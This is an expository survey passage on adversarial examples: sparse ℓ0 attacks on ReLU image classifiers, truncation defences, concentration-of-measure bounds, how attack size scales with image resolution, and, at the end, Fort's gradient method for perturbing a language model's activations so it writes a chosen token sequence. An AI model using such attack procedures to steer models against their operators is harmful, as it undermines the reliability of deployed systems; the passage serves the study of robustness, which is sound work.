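In a ReLU network, the equations change whenever a unit switches on or off. Shamir and colleagues deal with this by moving in stages:

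1. Take any input y with the target label and draw a straight line from x to y. The network's scores along this line form a path made of straight pieces.
2. Choose m coordinates of x and leave the others unchanged.
3. Solve the m equations for the change that moves the scores along the path, and follow it until a unit switches or the path bends.
4. Solve the new equations and continue until the scores equal those of y.

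The attacker changes the same m coordinates at every stage, so the ℓ0 size of the total change never exceeds m. This argument doesn't limit the ℓ2 size, because many small steps can add up to a large change. An attacker who controls exactly m coordinates can get stuck at a switching point if the solution on each side leads back to the other. One extra coordinate gives the attacker a choice of directions and so a way to get past the switching point, which is why the predicted number of coordinates needed is m + 1.

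Shamir and colleagues tested this on a small network for handwritten digits, with ten classes and 784 inputs. They found no solution with ten pixels, but by changing the same 11 pixels each time, they made the network classify an image of a 7 as each of the other nine digits and matched all ten target scores. Many of the runs failed, and the demonstration covers only this one network.

The argument makes three assumptions:

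- Inputs can take any real value. In a real image the solution may require a pixel brighter than white, and the pixel range then forces the attacker to use more coordinates.
- The equations have a solution in every linear region the attacker passes through. For random weights this is almost certain.
- The attacker reaches the target scores after finitely many steps. Shamir and colleagues could not rule out an endless series of ever shorter steps that stops short of the target.

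Most attackers also don't need to match every score. In the two-class example, raising the first coordinate by more than 2 is enough to make the second score larger. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the argument implies that about 1,001 coordinates are enough, but σ-zero needed a median of only five to get any wrong label from ResNet-18.

Shamir and colleagues made a second count for attackers who only need to cross certain boundaries. Suppose 20 random linear boundaries divide the input space into about a million regions, according to which side of each boundary a point lies on. An attacker who changes two given coordinates far enough can reach 40 of these regions. With 250 inputs there are 31,125 pairs of coordinates, or about 1.2 million combinations of pair and region. Many pairs reach the same regions, and in a simulation the pairs together covered about 35% of all regions, but this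 share rose quickly towards 100% as the number of inputs grew.

Shamir and colleagues inferred that adversarial training can't remove adversarial examples that change only a few coordinates, since it changes neither the number of classes nor the piecewise-linear form of the network. The CIFAR-100 results don't contradict this, because the attacker there had to keep pixels within their valid range, and ten pixels give only 30 coordinates for 100 classes.

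### Why a plain sum breaks and a truncated sum survives

The counting argument depends on the model responding without limit to a large enough input. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) studies what a classifier without this weakness could achieve. In the simplest case, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of the n inputs equals the label divided by √n, plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single input provides almost no information about the label. The sum of all inputs, divided by √n, has a mean equal to the label and a standard deviation of 1. Without an attacker, the sign of this sum is the best guess of the label, and it is wrong about 16% of the time.

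An attacker who controls one input can make this classifier wrong every time by setting that input to a huge number with the wrong sign. This works on any weighted sum, because nothing limits how much one term can contribute.

Truncation removes this weakness. The classifier sorts the terms, discards the k largest and the k smallest, and adds up the rest. Suppose the terms are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.4, which add up to 2.5. If an attacker changes the first to −100, the plain sum drops to −98.4. With k = 1, the truncated sum is 2.0 before the attack. After the attack, the classifier discards −100 and 0.8, and the remaining terms add up to 0.8, so the decision stays the same.

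The best attack can still do some damage. It moves the k largest terms to the bottom, where the classifier discards them along with the k largest of the rest, so the truncated sum equals the original total without its 2k largest terms. With 10,000 inputs, altering one removes the two largest terms, which add up to about 0.07 on average, and raises the error rate from 16% to about 18%. Altering ten removes the 20 largest, about 0.63 in total, and raises the error rate to about 36%.

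For large n, Delgosha and colleagues prove that there is a threshold near √n:

- If k grows more slowly than √(n/log n), the error of the truncated classifier approaches the 16% it would have without an attacker.
- If k is at least √n × log n, no classifier does appreciably better than guessing.

The second half of the proof constructs an attack that removes all information about the label from the inputs. The attacker, who knows the label, replaces some of the inputs that share its sign with random numbers between −1 and 1. They choose the replacement probability so that, after the attack, each input has the same distribution under both labels. The two distributions were almost identical before the attack, so the attacker replaces only about 0.8√n of the n inputs on average, or 80 out of 10,000.

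The √n threshold is sharp only in the limit of large n. In the example with 10,000 inputs, √n is 100, but ten changes already do considerable damage. The proven bound on the error is even weaker. For an input the size of a colour photograph, it guarantees better-than-chance accuracy only up to k = 2, although the truncated classifier performs much better than the bound guarantees.

If some inputs are more informative than others, a classifier may be more robust if it ignores the most informative one. Suppose one of a million inputs has a signal of 0.01 and the others have signals of about 0.001. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the analysis by Delgosha and colleagues guarantees resistance to about 100 altered inputs if the classifier keeps the strong input and about 1,000 if it discards it. The strong input has a large weight, so altering it helps an attacker more. With other patterns of signal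 strength, there is no sharp threshold, and every gain in robustness reduces ordinary accuracy.

*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends the threshold, and the result that truncation is optimal, to other kinds of noise. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) combines truncation with adversarial training and proves that the combination is close to optimal in the Gaussian model.

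For a colour photograph √n is about 388, but the image classifiers above often failed with fewer than 50 altered values. This gap suggests that networks are vulnerable partly because of how they add up their inputs, since a ReLU passes on any positive value in full, however large. It doesn't prove that a better classifier could resist hundreds of changes, because photographs don't follow the Gaussian model.

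### Choosing coordinates before or after seeing the input

In all these attacks, the attacker sees the input before choosing which coordinates to alter. Functions that map n bits to a yes or a no show how much this helps. Suppose the function is a majority vote among 10,001 bits, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. One attacker controls a fixed coalition of k bits and sets them after seeing the rest. Another sees the whole input and can then flip any k bits. The table gives each attacker's chance of getting a yes.

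| k | Fixed coalition | Any k bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 58% |
| 100 | 84% | 98% |
| 200 | 98% | over 99.9% |

About half the bits in a fixed coalition of k bits would have been yes votes anyway, so the coalition gains only k/2 votes on average. The second attacker flips only no votes, so it gains k. For majority, then, an attacker who can freely choose which bits to flip needs about half as many, but both attackers need on the order of √n bits.

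Other functions resist fixed coalitions much better. The influence of a bit is the probability that flipping it changes the output. If the function outputs yes for half of all inputs, the influences add up to at least 1, so some bit has an influence of at least 1/n. Kahn, Kalai and Linial raised this bound to the order of (log n)/n in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* (1988). Adding this bit to the coalition raises the chance of a yes by half its influence. An attacker who keeps adding the most influential remaining bit can therefore secure a yes almost every time with a coalition on the order of n/log n. In 1993, Ajtai and Linial constructed a function that nearly reaches this limit. Coalitions much smaller than n/(log n)² have almost no influence on it.

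An attacker who sees the input first never needs that many. For any function that outputs yes on half of all inputs, a number of changes on the order of √n is enough:

1. Let d be the smallest number of bits the attacker has to change to get a yes. For half of all inputs, d is 0.
2. Changing one bit changes d by at most 1. For such a quantity, McDiarmid's inequality limits the probability of being t or more below the average to e^(−2t²/n), and the same limit applies above it.
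3. Since d is 0 half the time, its average can be at most about 0.59√n. A higher average would make 0 too rare.
4. For 99% of inputs, d is at most about 1.52√n above its average, so 2.11√n changes are enough. With 10,000 bits, that is 211.

The proof works for any product distribution, meaning the inputs are independent but need not be bits or have the same distribution. It shows that a successful change exists but not how to find it. Shamir and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Shafahi and colleagues with the same √n scaling, for classifiers whose inputs lie between 0 and 1.

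The argument also gives another reason for the upper side of the Gaussian threshold. In that model, the coordinates are independent once the label is fixed, and any classifier misclassifies at least 16% of the inputs with one of the two labels. An attacker can therefore make the classifier wrong on nearly every input with that label by changing on the order of √n coordinates. This raises the overall error to about one half, the same as guessing.

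This holds only if the bits are independent, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. If a single sensor supplied all 10,001 bits of the majority vote, they would always agree, and an attacker would have to change 5,001 of them to reverse the outcome.

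## Does a larger input make a model easier to attack?

An attacker who could flip any of 10,001 bits needed only on the order of √n flips to win a majority vote among them, so the share of the input they had to change shrank as the input grew. Some researchers have concluded from results like this that large inputs make adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier. That geometric claim requires data that spread widely over the input space, which photographs don't. Whether trained networks become easier to attack as their inputs grow is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment. In most tests they do when the change is measured as an average per pixel, but some networks become harder to attack when it is measured as total ℓ2 distance. In all of this work the attacker controls every dimension, so k grows with n.

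### In many dimensions, almost every point is near a large set

The geometric argument relies on concentration of measure: in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set of substantial volume. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, a hemisphere and all the points within 0.1 of it cover 55% of the surface. The share rises to about 84% in 100 dimensions and at least 99.6% in 1,000. This happens because the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so its distance from the equator is typically about 1/√n. In 1,000 dimensions, almost the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator.

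An isoperimetric inequality guarantees that no set covering half the sphere's surface grows less than a half sphere does when expanded by the same distance. The argument therefore applies to every possible classifier, wherever its boundaries are.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for images. An image with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in a cube with n dimensions and a volume of 1. Suppose that the probability density of a class never exceeds U, and that the classifier gives that class's label to at most half the cube. Take a random input from the class. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that an attacker can make it do so, is at least

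1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, but its proof gives π, as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026). The proof has three steps:

1. The points that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half the cube.
2. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, everything lies within ε of those points except a region with a volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε).
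3. Only inputs in that region are safe. Their probability is at most the region's volume times the highest density, U.

If a class's inputs are spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1, and a budget of 1 is enough to attack at least 99.3% of them. The bound does not contain n, but when the budget is spread evenly across an input's values, each value changes less in a larger input. A budget of 1 changes each value of a 28 by 28 digit by 0.036 and each value of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 0.0026, which is less than one step of brightness.

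However, the attacker may not be able to spread the change evenly. Suppose the correct label depends only on whether the first pixel is above 0.5, and the classifier checks this. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can defeat it on every input, but only by visibly changing that pixel. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attack succeeds on 20% of uniformly distributed inputs, whether n is ten or a million. The theorem therefore implies little about ℓ∞ attacks on the cube. Shafahi and colleagues found sets that nearly reach their ℓ∞ limit, so a better proof would not tighten that limit much.

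### Other assumptions that lead to similar conclusions

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial problem with two classes, each lying on its own sphere around a shared centre. According to *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), state-of-the-art networks had adversarial examples at most points even in this simple setting. The paper also notes that the result applies only to specific classifiers. A classifier that measured an input's distance from the centre would label every point correctly and resist any change much smaller than the gap between the spheres.

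Mahloujifar and colleagues assumed that the classifier makes some errors, and counted an attack as successful if it moves an input to a point that the classifier gets wrong. They proved that such attacks are unavoidable for any distribution with strong enough concentration of measure, including the uniform distribution on the cube. The inequality behind Shafahi and colleagues' theorem implies that if a classifier is wrong on only 1% of the cube, 99% of uniformly distributed inputs lie within an ℓ2 distance of 1.86 of an error, whatever n is. This argument doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, but Shafahi and colleagues' theorem still does, because it counts any change of label as a success. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also distinguishes theories that rely on ordinary errors from theories that cover even error-free classifiers.

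*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* summarises a theorem by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi about images generated by a smooth function of a vector of normally distributed random numbers. No classifier of these images can resist changes of length about 1 in that vector, even though the vector's own length grows with the square root of its number of entries. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies this kind of geometry to networks with random weights.

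### When a robust classifier can exist

People recognise objects in photographs despite small changes, which suggests that no general law rules out robust classifiers. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, found that for a robust classifier to exist, a class must occupy a tiny part of the input space. They call such a class "concentrated", but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localised", because concentration of measure is almost the opposite condition.

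Pal and colleagues first proved that robustness requires localisation. Suppose all inputs lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, and a classifier resists ℓ2 changes of size ε on most inputs from some class. Those inputs must lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to the class. Removing an outer layer of thickness ε from the region leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume. With 784 dimensions and an ε of 0.1, that is about 10⁻³⁶, so most of the class must be localised in a tiny fraction of the region.

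Localisation alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set, so Pal and colleagues added a condition on separation. Each class k needs a set Sₖ that contains its inputs with probability at least 1 − δ, and the probability that an input from class k lies within 2ε of any other class's set must be at most γ. A classifier can then give the label k to everything within ε of Sₖ, after removing any overlaps between classes. An attacker who can change an input by at most ε causes this classifier to make an error with probability at most δ + γ.

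One of their examples shows how this avoids the geometric bound. One class surrounds a fixed point on a high-dimensional sphere, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class has no upper limit, so U is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Yet a classifier with its boundary at a distance of 0.1 from the point is robust. An attacker who can move an input by at most 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of the first class across the boundary, and almost none of the second. If the classes are equally common, about 5% of inputs are vulnerable.

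This result does not refute the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which assumes a bounded density. Pal and colleagues proved that such a classifier exists under their conditions, but they did not show how to train one, and finding it could still be computationally hard.

### Why the geometric bound says nothing about photographs

U grows very quickly with n if a class fills slightly less than the whole cube. If the class's inputs are spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides of 0.9, their density is (1/0.9)ⁿ. The theorem then guarantees nothing until the budget reaches about 0.18 × √n, enough to change every value by 0.18. This per-value threshold is the same for every n, so the guarantee no longer gets stronger as inputs grow.

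Shafahi and colleagues recognised that photographs may lie on a low-dimensional surface, in which case U is infinite. They suggested adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the data some volume, and then applying the theorem to the noisy images. This is formally correct but helps very little, because noise of up to 8/255 in either direction spreads each value over a range of only 0.063. If the photographs themselves vary in few directions, the guarantee starts at changes of about 0.94 per value, nearly the whole pixel range.

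Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure the volume of real classes. For each class, they identified the directions in which its images vary most (the principal components) and found the smallest box aligned with them that contained all the images. They reported λ, where the box's volume is e^(−λn) and n is the number of input dimensions. A class that fills the whole cube has a λ of 0, and a λ of 0.69 means that the geometric mean of the box's side lengths is half the pixel range.

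They did this for photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated images, at 32 to 96 pixels a side. From the smallest size to the largest, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for seeds, from 0.82 to 2.27 for food and from 1.28 to 2.70 for generated images. The lowest λ for any class was 0.66, and even for that class the theorem doesn't apply to changes smaller than about 0.46 per value. Successful attacks in the same paper typically changed each value by 0.001 to 0.01. The bound would apply to changes that small only if λ were below about 0.0003.

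The rise in λ could be partly an artefact of having too few images. Each class of seeds has only 300 photographs, which vary in at most 299 directions, so their box has no volume in a space with thousands of dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore flipped, rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed the originals to make at least 30,000 images per class. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. A colour image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 dimensions, so at that size they had barely more images than dimensions, compared with about ten times as many at 32 by 32. A shortage of images makes the box look too thin, and the shortage gets worse as n grows.

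The conclusion that the bound is empty is much safer, because even the lowest estimate would have to be about 2,000 times too high to change it. But an empty bound doesn't show that a robust classifier for these images exists. The classes would also have to be well separated, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check for real images.

### Why an untrained network's gradients grow with its input

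Geometry does not establish whether larger photographs are easier to attack, so the cause of any increase in vulnerability may lie in the networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues traced one cause to the way developers set the initial weights. A unit with n inputs usually starts with random weights of size about 1/√n, which keeps its output from growing or shrinking as n changes. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the harmful direction therefore changes the output by roughly ε × n × 1/√n = ε√n. If the weights stayed the same size as n grew, the change would be proportional to n.

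For a deep ReLU network, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same result by following every path from an input to the output:

1. The slope for one input is a sum over paths. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are active, and otherwise zero.
2. The weights are independent and average zero, so the products of different paths cancel on average. The expected square of the slope is the number of paths times the average squared contribution of one path.
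3. A weight into a unit with d inputs has a variance of 2/d, and half the units are inactive, so each layer multiplies the squared contribution by 1/d. The number of paths cancels all of these factors except the 1/n from the input layer.

Each slope is therefore about 1/√n in size, so the gradient's ℓ2 norm is about 1 and its ℓ1 norm is about √n. The same holds for convolutional networks under mild conditions, but the proof does not cover residual networks such as ResNet-50.

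These norms imply that the effect of a larger input depends on the attacker's budget. The attacker's effect grows as √n if the limit on each value is fixed, but does not grow if the ℓ2 budget is fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argued that an ℓ2 budget should grow as √n, because a larger image is a longer vector and the ratio between the image and the change should stay the same. Under that convention, the effect grows as √n for every ℓp norm.

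Unlike the experiments on image size, the calculation also separates the effect of the input size n from that of k, the number of inputs the attacker controls. An ℓ∞ budget of ε has an effect of about εk/√n, which shrinks if n grows while k stays fixed. At least in an untrained network, a larger input therefore helps the attacker only if k grows faster than √n.

### Enlarged images as a test

To see whether training removes the trend, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. They trained separate convolutional networks for each size, all with the same number of parameters. In the networks for larger images, they spaced out the weights of each convolution so that it covered the same part of the picture. The PGD attack could change each value by up to 0.08% of the pixel range.

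After training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √n. Networks with larger inputs were more vulnerable, although accuracy without an attack was the same at every size. Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no information and doesn't make the image harder to classify. A network could average each block of copied pixels and apply the classifier for small images, and ℓ∞ attacks would then work no better than before. The extra vulnerability must therefore come from the network and its training.

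As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues strengthened adversarial training, the growth of vulnerability with √n slowed and eventually disappeared, although accuracy began to fall at about that point. At a given accuracy, adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at every input size. Even without adversarial training, the size of the gradients on training images stopped depending on n after about 50 passes through the data, but on test images it continued to scale as √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks fall back towards their initial behaviour away from the points they trained on.

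How a network shrinks an image from layer to layer also matters. Many networks do this by skipping positions. Averaging neighbouring values instead uses fixed weights that are smaller than the usual random ones. In theory, if a network shrinks its input to a single position only by averaging, its ℓ1 gradient norm does not depend on n. In tests on CIFAR-10 at its normal size, averaging made trained networks more robust at almost the same accuracy, but the improvement in robustness was smaller than the theory predicted.

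### The objection that the score grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, rejected the argument that large inputs cause vulnerability. They pointed out that an attack's effect on a linear score grows with the number of input dimensions, n, but so does the score itself if the pixels and weights keep the same distribution. The attacker then has a larger margin to overcome, which cancels the attack's larger effect.

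To test whether a larger input makes a model easier to attack, researchers enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which multiplies the number of input dimensions by 51. They filled in the new pixels by interpolation and added a little noise to both versions. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread evenly, these changes come to 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, so the larger images were hardly easier to attack.

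They also constructed two classes of 100 by 100 images with noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A trained linear classifier ignores the noise and adds up the pixels in the right half, so an attacker has to turn all 5,000 of those pixels grey to reach the decision boundary. No small change to an image fools the classifier, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

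Both this result and the √n growth can be correct, because a score grows in proportion to n only if the weights match the difference between the classes. Suppose every pixel is 0.1 above grey in one class and 0.1 below grey in the other. If the classifier's weights are equal and positive, its score grows in proportion to n, and an attacker has to shift every pixel by 0.1 whatever n is. If the weights have random signs instead, the total for each class is typically only about √n times a single term, but the classifier still separates the classes perfectly. An attacker who matches the signs then has to shift each pixel by only about 0.1/√n, which is 0.0036 for 784 pixels and 0.0005 for 40,000. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier had learned weights that resembled the difference between its classes, an average 3 minus an average 7. A deep network starts with random weights, and the gradients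 on new images suggest that training only partly replaces them.

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged images of digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of copies. They proved that the best possible classifier for the enlarged images resists ℓ2 changes b times as large. Averaging each block turns an attack of ℓ2 size bε on the large image into one of size at most ε on the small image, and copying the pixels of an attack of size ε on the small image gives one of size bε on the large image. The larger problem is no harder, because the ℓ2 norm of the image also grows by a factor of b.

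Networks with ordinary training did not achieve this and were far easier to fool on enlarged digits than on the originals. Adversarially trained networks came close to the robustness the theorem allows. The ℓ2 change needed to fool them about doubled from 28 to 56 pixels a side and again from 56 to 112. Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10 images, which have nearly as many (3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable with either kind of training. They concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than their number of dimensions.

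### Photographs at four sizes

Enlarged digits contain no new detail, unlike photographs taken at a higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore began with high-resolution images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, which gives between 12,288 and 480,000 dimensions. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
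- ResynthDB has 17,411 images from ten AI image generators, and the task is to tell which generator made each one.

For each dataset and size, the researchers trained four types of network in four ways each, for a total of 192 networks. Three types were convolutional (MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50). The fourth added a small trainable classifier to CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and text. One version of each network had no defence, one used adversarial training, and the other two passed images through either JPEG compression or a denoising network before classifying them.

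The attack followed the gradient in small steps until the label changed, with no effective limit on distance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues recorded the mean squared error, the average squared change per colour value. They then found the error sufficient to fool a network on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. The table gives this figure, in millionths, for the most robust of the 16 networks at each size.

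| Dataset | 64 pixels a side | 128 | 256 | 400 | Fall from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 | 15 times |
| Food-30 | 316 | 149 | 87 | 57 | 6 times |
| ResynthDB | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 23 times |

The required error fell on every dataset. It also fell at other success rates and for the weaker networks. On Food-30, it fell by a factor of about 5 to 28 across the 16 combinations of network and defence. Haldar and colleagues' test with photographs of dogs and churches had suggested the same trend under ℓ∞.

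Defending a network sometimes mattered more than the size of its input. With images 400 pixels a side, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30 withstood 33 times as much squared error as the undefended version at that size, and four times as much as the undefended version at 64 pixels a side. Larger images also improved ordinary accuracy, so networks for larger images could still label more images correctly when the adversarial changes were very small. In a similar test on 12 classes of ImageNet photographs, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks combined accuracy and robustness better at the original 256 pixels a side than on shrunken copies. A developer can therefore benefit from a larger input even if it makes each correct decision easier to overturn.

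The cause is hard to isolate because adversarial training may have been weaker per pixel for the networks with larger inputs. It used at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If that is the ℓ2 length of a step, as is usual in such attacks, no training example was more than 2 from its original. A change of that length is 0.018 per value at 64 pixels a side but only 0.003 at 400. Weaker training can't explain why the undefended networks followed the same trend.

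CLIP raises another problem because it resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not say whether they attacked the images before or after this step. If they attacked after resizing, the attacker controlled 150,528 dimensions at every image size, so the CLIP results don't show the effect of changing n. If they attacked before resizing, the number of dimensions the attacker controlled changed, but the network's input stayed the same size. CLIP was the most robust network only on ResynthDB at 400 pixels a side. Without CLIP, the most robust network there would have withstood an error of 1.5 millionths, and the fall would have been 48-fold instead of 23-fold.

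### Error per pixel or total distance?

Mean squared error divides the squared ℓ2 length of a change by n. Multiplying it by n and taking the square root gives the total ℓ2 distance, which most of the theory uses. Food-30 provides the cleanest comparison, because the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at all four sizes. Its error fell from 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.68 × 10⁻⁵, but the distance rose:

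- At 64 pixels a side, √(12,288 × 3.16 × 10⁻⁴) = 1.97.
- At 400 pixels a side, √(480,000 × 5.68 × 10⁻⁵) = 5.22.

The larger images are easier to attack if the limit is on the average change per value, since the typical change fell from about 4.5 steps of brightness to 1.9. But they are harder to attack if the limit is on the total ℓ2 change, since an attack needs 2.65 times as much.

The same conversion gives a rise from 2.9 to 4.6 on VegSeed and from 0.93 to 1.2 on ResynthDB. The ResynthDB rise depends on CLIP. If the attack came after resizing, the distance at 400 pixels a side was only about 0.7, and without CLIP the best network's distance was about 0.85. Either would be a fall from 0.93. Across all 16 combinations of network and defence, the total distance rose every time on Food-30. On ResynthDB it fell for seven combinations, all using MobileNet or ResNet-50, so those became easier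 to attack in both senses.

A rise in total distance does not mean that the larger network is more robust, because the images grow too. The ℓ2 length of an image rises by a factor of about 6.25 when its side grows from 64 to 400 pixels. If a network used the larger images as effectively as the smaller ones, the distance would rise by the same factor and the squared error per value would stay constant, as with the enlarged digits after adversarial training. If the distance stayed constant, as the theory for random weights predicts for a fixed margin, the squared error per value would fall by a factor of 39. The Food-30 network lies between these cases: its distance rose by a factor of 2.65, and its squared error per value fell by a factor of 5.6.

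For images, error per value is the more sensible measure because it compares the change with the picture in which it must go unnoticed. By that measure, there is strong evidence that ordinary training makes larger inputs more vulnerable. This evidence is less relevant to changes too fine for an 8-bit image file to store. Attacking the undefended ResNet-50 on ResynthDB at 400 pixels a side took a typical change of only 0.06 brightness steps, and an 8-bit file would lose most of that change unless the attack concentrated it on a few pixels.

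### Does size help an attacker who wants a particular label?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the geometric theorem to targeted attacks. The classes other than the input's own together fill at least half the cube, but the target class alone may fill much less. If its region has a volume of at least V, concentration of measure implies that an extra ℓ2 distance of about √(ln(1/V)/π) makes up for its small size. For a region that fills a thousandth of the cube, this distance is about 1.5, whatever n is. An untargeted budget with a fixed error per value grows as √n, so the extra distance becomes negligible by comparison. However, the theorem requires the same bounded density as the untargeted one, so it provides no guarantee for photographs either.

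In the experiments, targeted attacks needed more distortion than untargeted ones but were possible for every pair of original and target classes. The table shows the ratio of the mean squared error needed for 90% success in targeted attacks to that in untargeted attacks, again against the most robust networks.

| Dataset | Average target, 64 pixels a side | Average target, 400 | Hardest target, 64 | Hardest target, 400 |
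|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.8 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Food-30 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| ResynthDB | 3.5 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

As image size increased, the ratio of the squared change needed for a targeted attack to that for an untargeted one fell on VegSeed and Food-30. It did not fall on ResynthDB, where Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say the very small errors make the ratios less reliable. The ratios are smaller when measured in ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the squared change. On Food-30, an average target required 1.9 times the untargeted distance at 64 pixels a side and 1.6 times at 400.

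The paper also reports that the absolute gap in mean squared error shrank on every dataset, but that result again depends on dividing by n. On Food-30, the total ℓ2 distance needed to choose the label exceeded the distance needed to cause any error by 1.7 at 64 pixels a side and by 3.2 at 400. In larger photographs, choosing the label took less distance relative to causing any error, but the absolute difference between the two was greater.

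## How much of a language model's output can each controlled dimension determine?

An ImageNet classifier chooses one of 1,000 labels, so an attacker who dictates its answer determines about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000). A language model outputs a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each token can carry up to 15.6 bits, so an attacker who dictates 100 tokens determines about 1,560 bits. An attack's effect on a language model can therefore be measured by the number of tokens it dictates.

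A language model first converts each input token into a vector of d numbers, called the token's activation, and all later layers compute with these vectors. An input of s tokens therefore has n = s × d dimensions, and an attacker who controls the activations of a of these tokens controls k = a × d dimensions.

### Dictating text through activations

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much text such an attacker can dictate. The attacker adds a perturbation to the activations of the first a tokens and tries to make the model continue with a particular sequence of t tokens. Fort drew both the input and the target at random from the vocabulary, so the target was gibberish that the model would never write unprompted. The search for a perturbation works as follows:

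1. Append the target to the input, convert everything to activations and add the perturbation to the first a vectors.
2. At each position in the target, compute the probability that the model gives to the correct next token.
3. Use the gradient to adjust the perturbation so that these probabilities rise.
4. Stop when the correct token is the model's top choice at every position, or after 300 adjustments.

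A model that always picks its most likely token will write the whole target by itself if that token matches the target at every position.

Attacks nearly always succeed when the target output is short and nearly always fail when it is long. Fort defined t_max as the target length at which the success rate falls to 50%, and found that it grows in proportion to a, the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker controls. The slope, κ, is the attack multiplier, the number of output tokens the attacker can determine per controlled input token.

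Fort also weakened the attacker in two ways. One was to allow changes to only a random fraction f of the dimensions. The other was to require a single perturbation to work on n_c different inputs at once, each with its own target. The full law is

t_max = κ × f × a / n_c.

Since k is now f × a × d, this is the same as t_max = (κ/d) × k / n_c. The length of the text is proportional to the number of controlled dimensions, and the attacker has to divide it among the inputs.

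Fort tested all three factors on EleutherAI's Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 2,048 dimensions per token, varying a and n_c from 1 to 8 and f from 1/8 to 1. The results lay close to a single line with a κ of about 128. An attacker who controls one full vector can thus dictate about 128 tokens, and one who controls a random quarter of its dimensions can dictate about 32. Two full vectors that must work on eight inputs also give about 32 tokens per input.

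The 50% threshold is lenient, and its meaning is not entirely clear. In Fort's text, an attack succeeds only if the model produces the whole target, but the plot labels describe the fraction of target tokens predicted correctly. If the labels are right, the model predicted only about half of the 128 target tokens correctly.

An attacked vector can control tokens far away from it, though it controls fewer as the distance grows. On Pythia-70M, the smallest Pythia model tested, Fort placed up to 2,000 random tokens between the attacked vector and the target. The attack multiplier stayed at about 24 tokens per vector for the first 100 tokens of separation, then fell with the logarithm of the distance to about eight at 2,000.

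### Counting bits in and bits out

A counting argument gives an upper bound on κ. Suppose each of the d numbers in an activation is stored with p bits, and the vocabulary has V tokens.

1. One vector has dp bits, so it has at most 2^(dp) possible settings.
2. There are V^t possible texts of t tokens, so specifying one takes t × log₂ V bits.
3. Each setting makes the model write one text. An attacker who can produce every text of length t therefore needs at least as many settings as there are texts, which means that t can be at most dp / log₂ V.

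In Pythia-1.4B, one vector has d = 2,048 dimensions of p = 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits in total. A token from the vocabulary of V = 50,304 carries 15.6 bits, so one vector can determine at most about 2,100 tokens. Requiring success on only half of the possible target texts barely raises this limit, because it takes only one bit less than reaching all of them.

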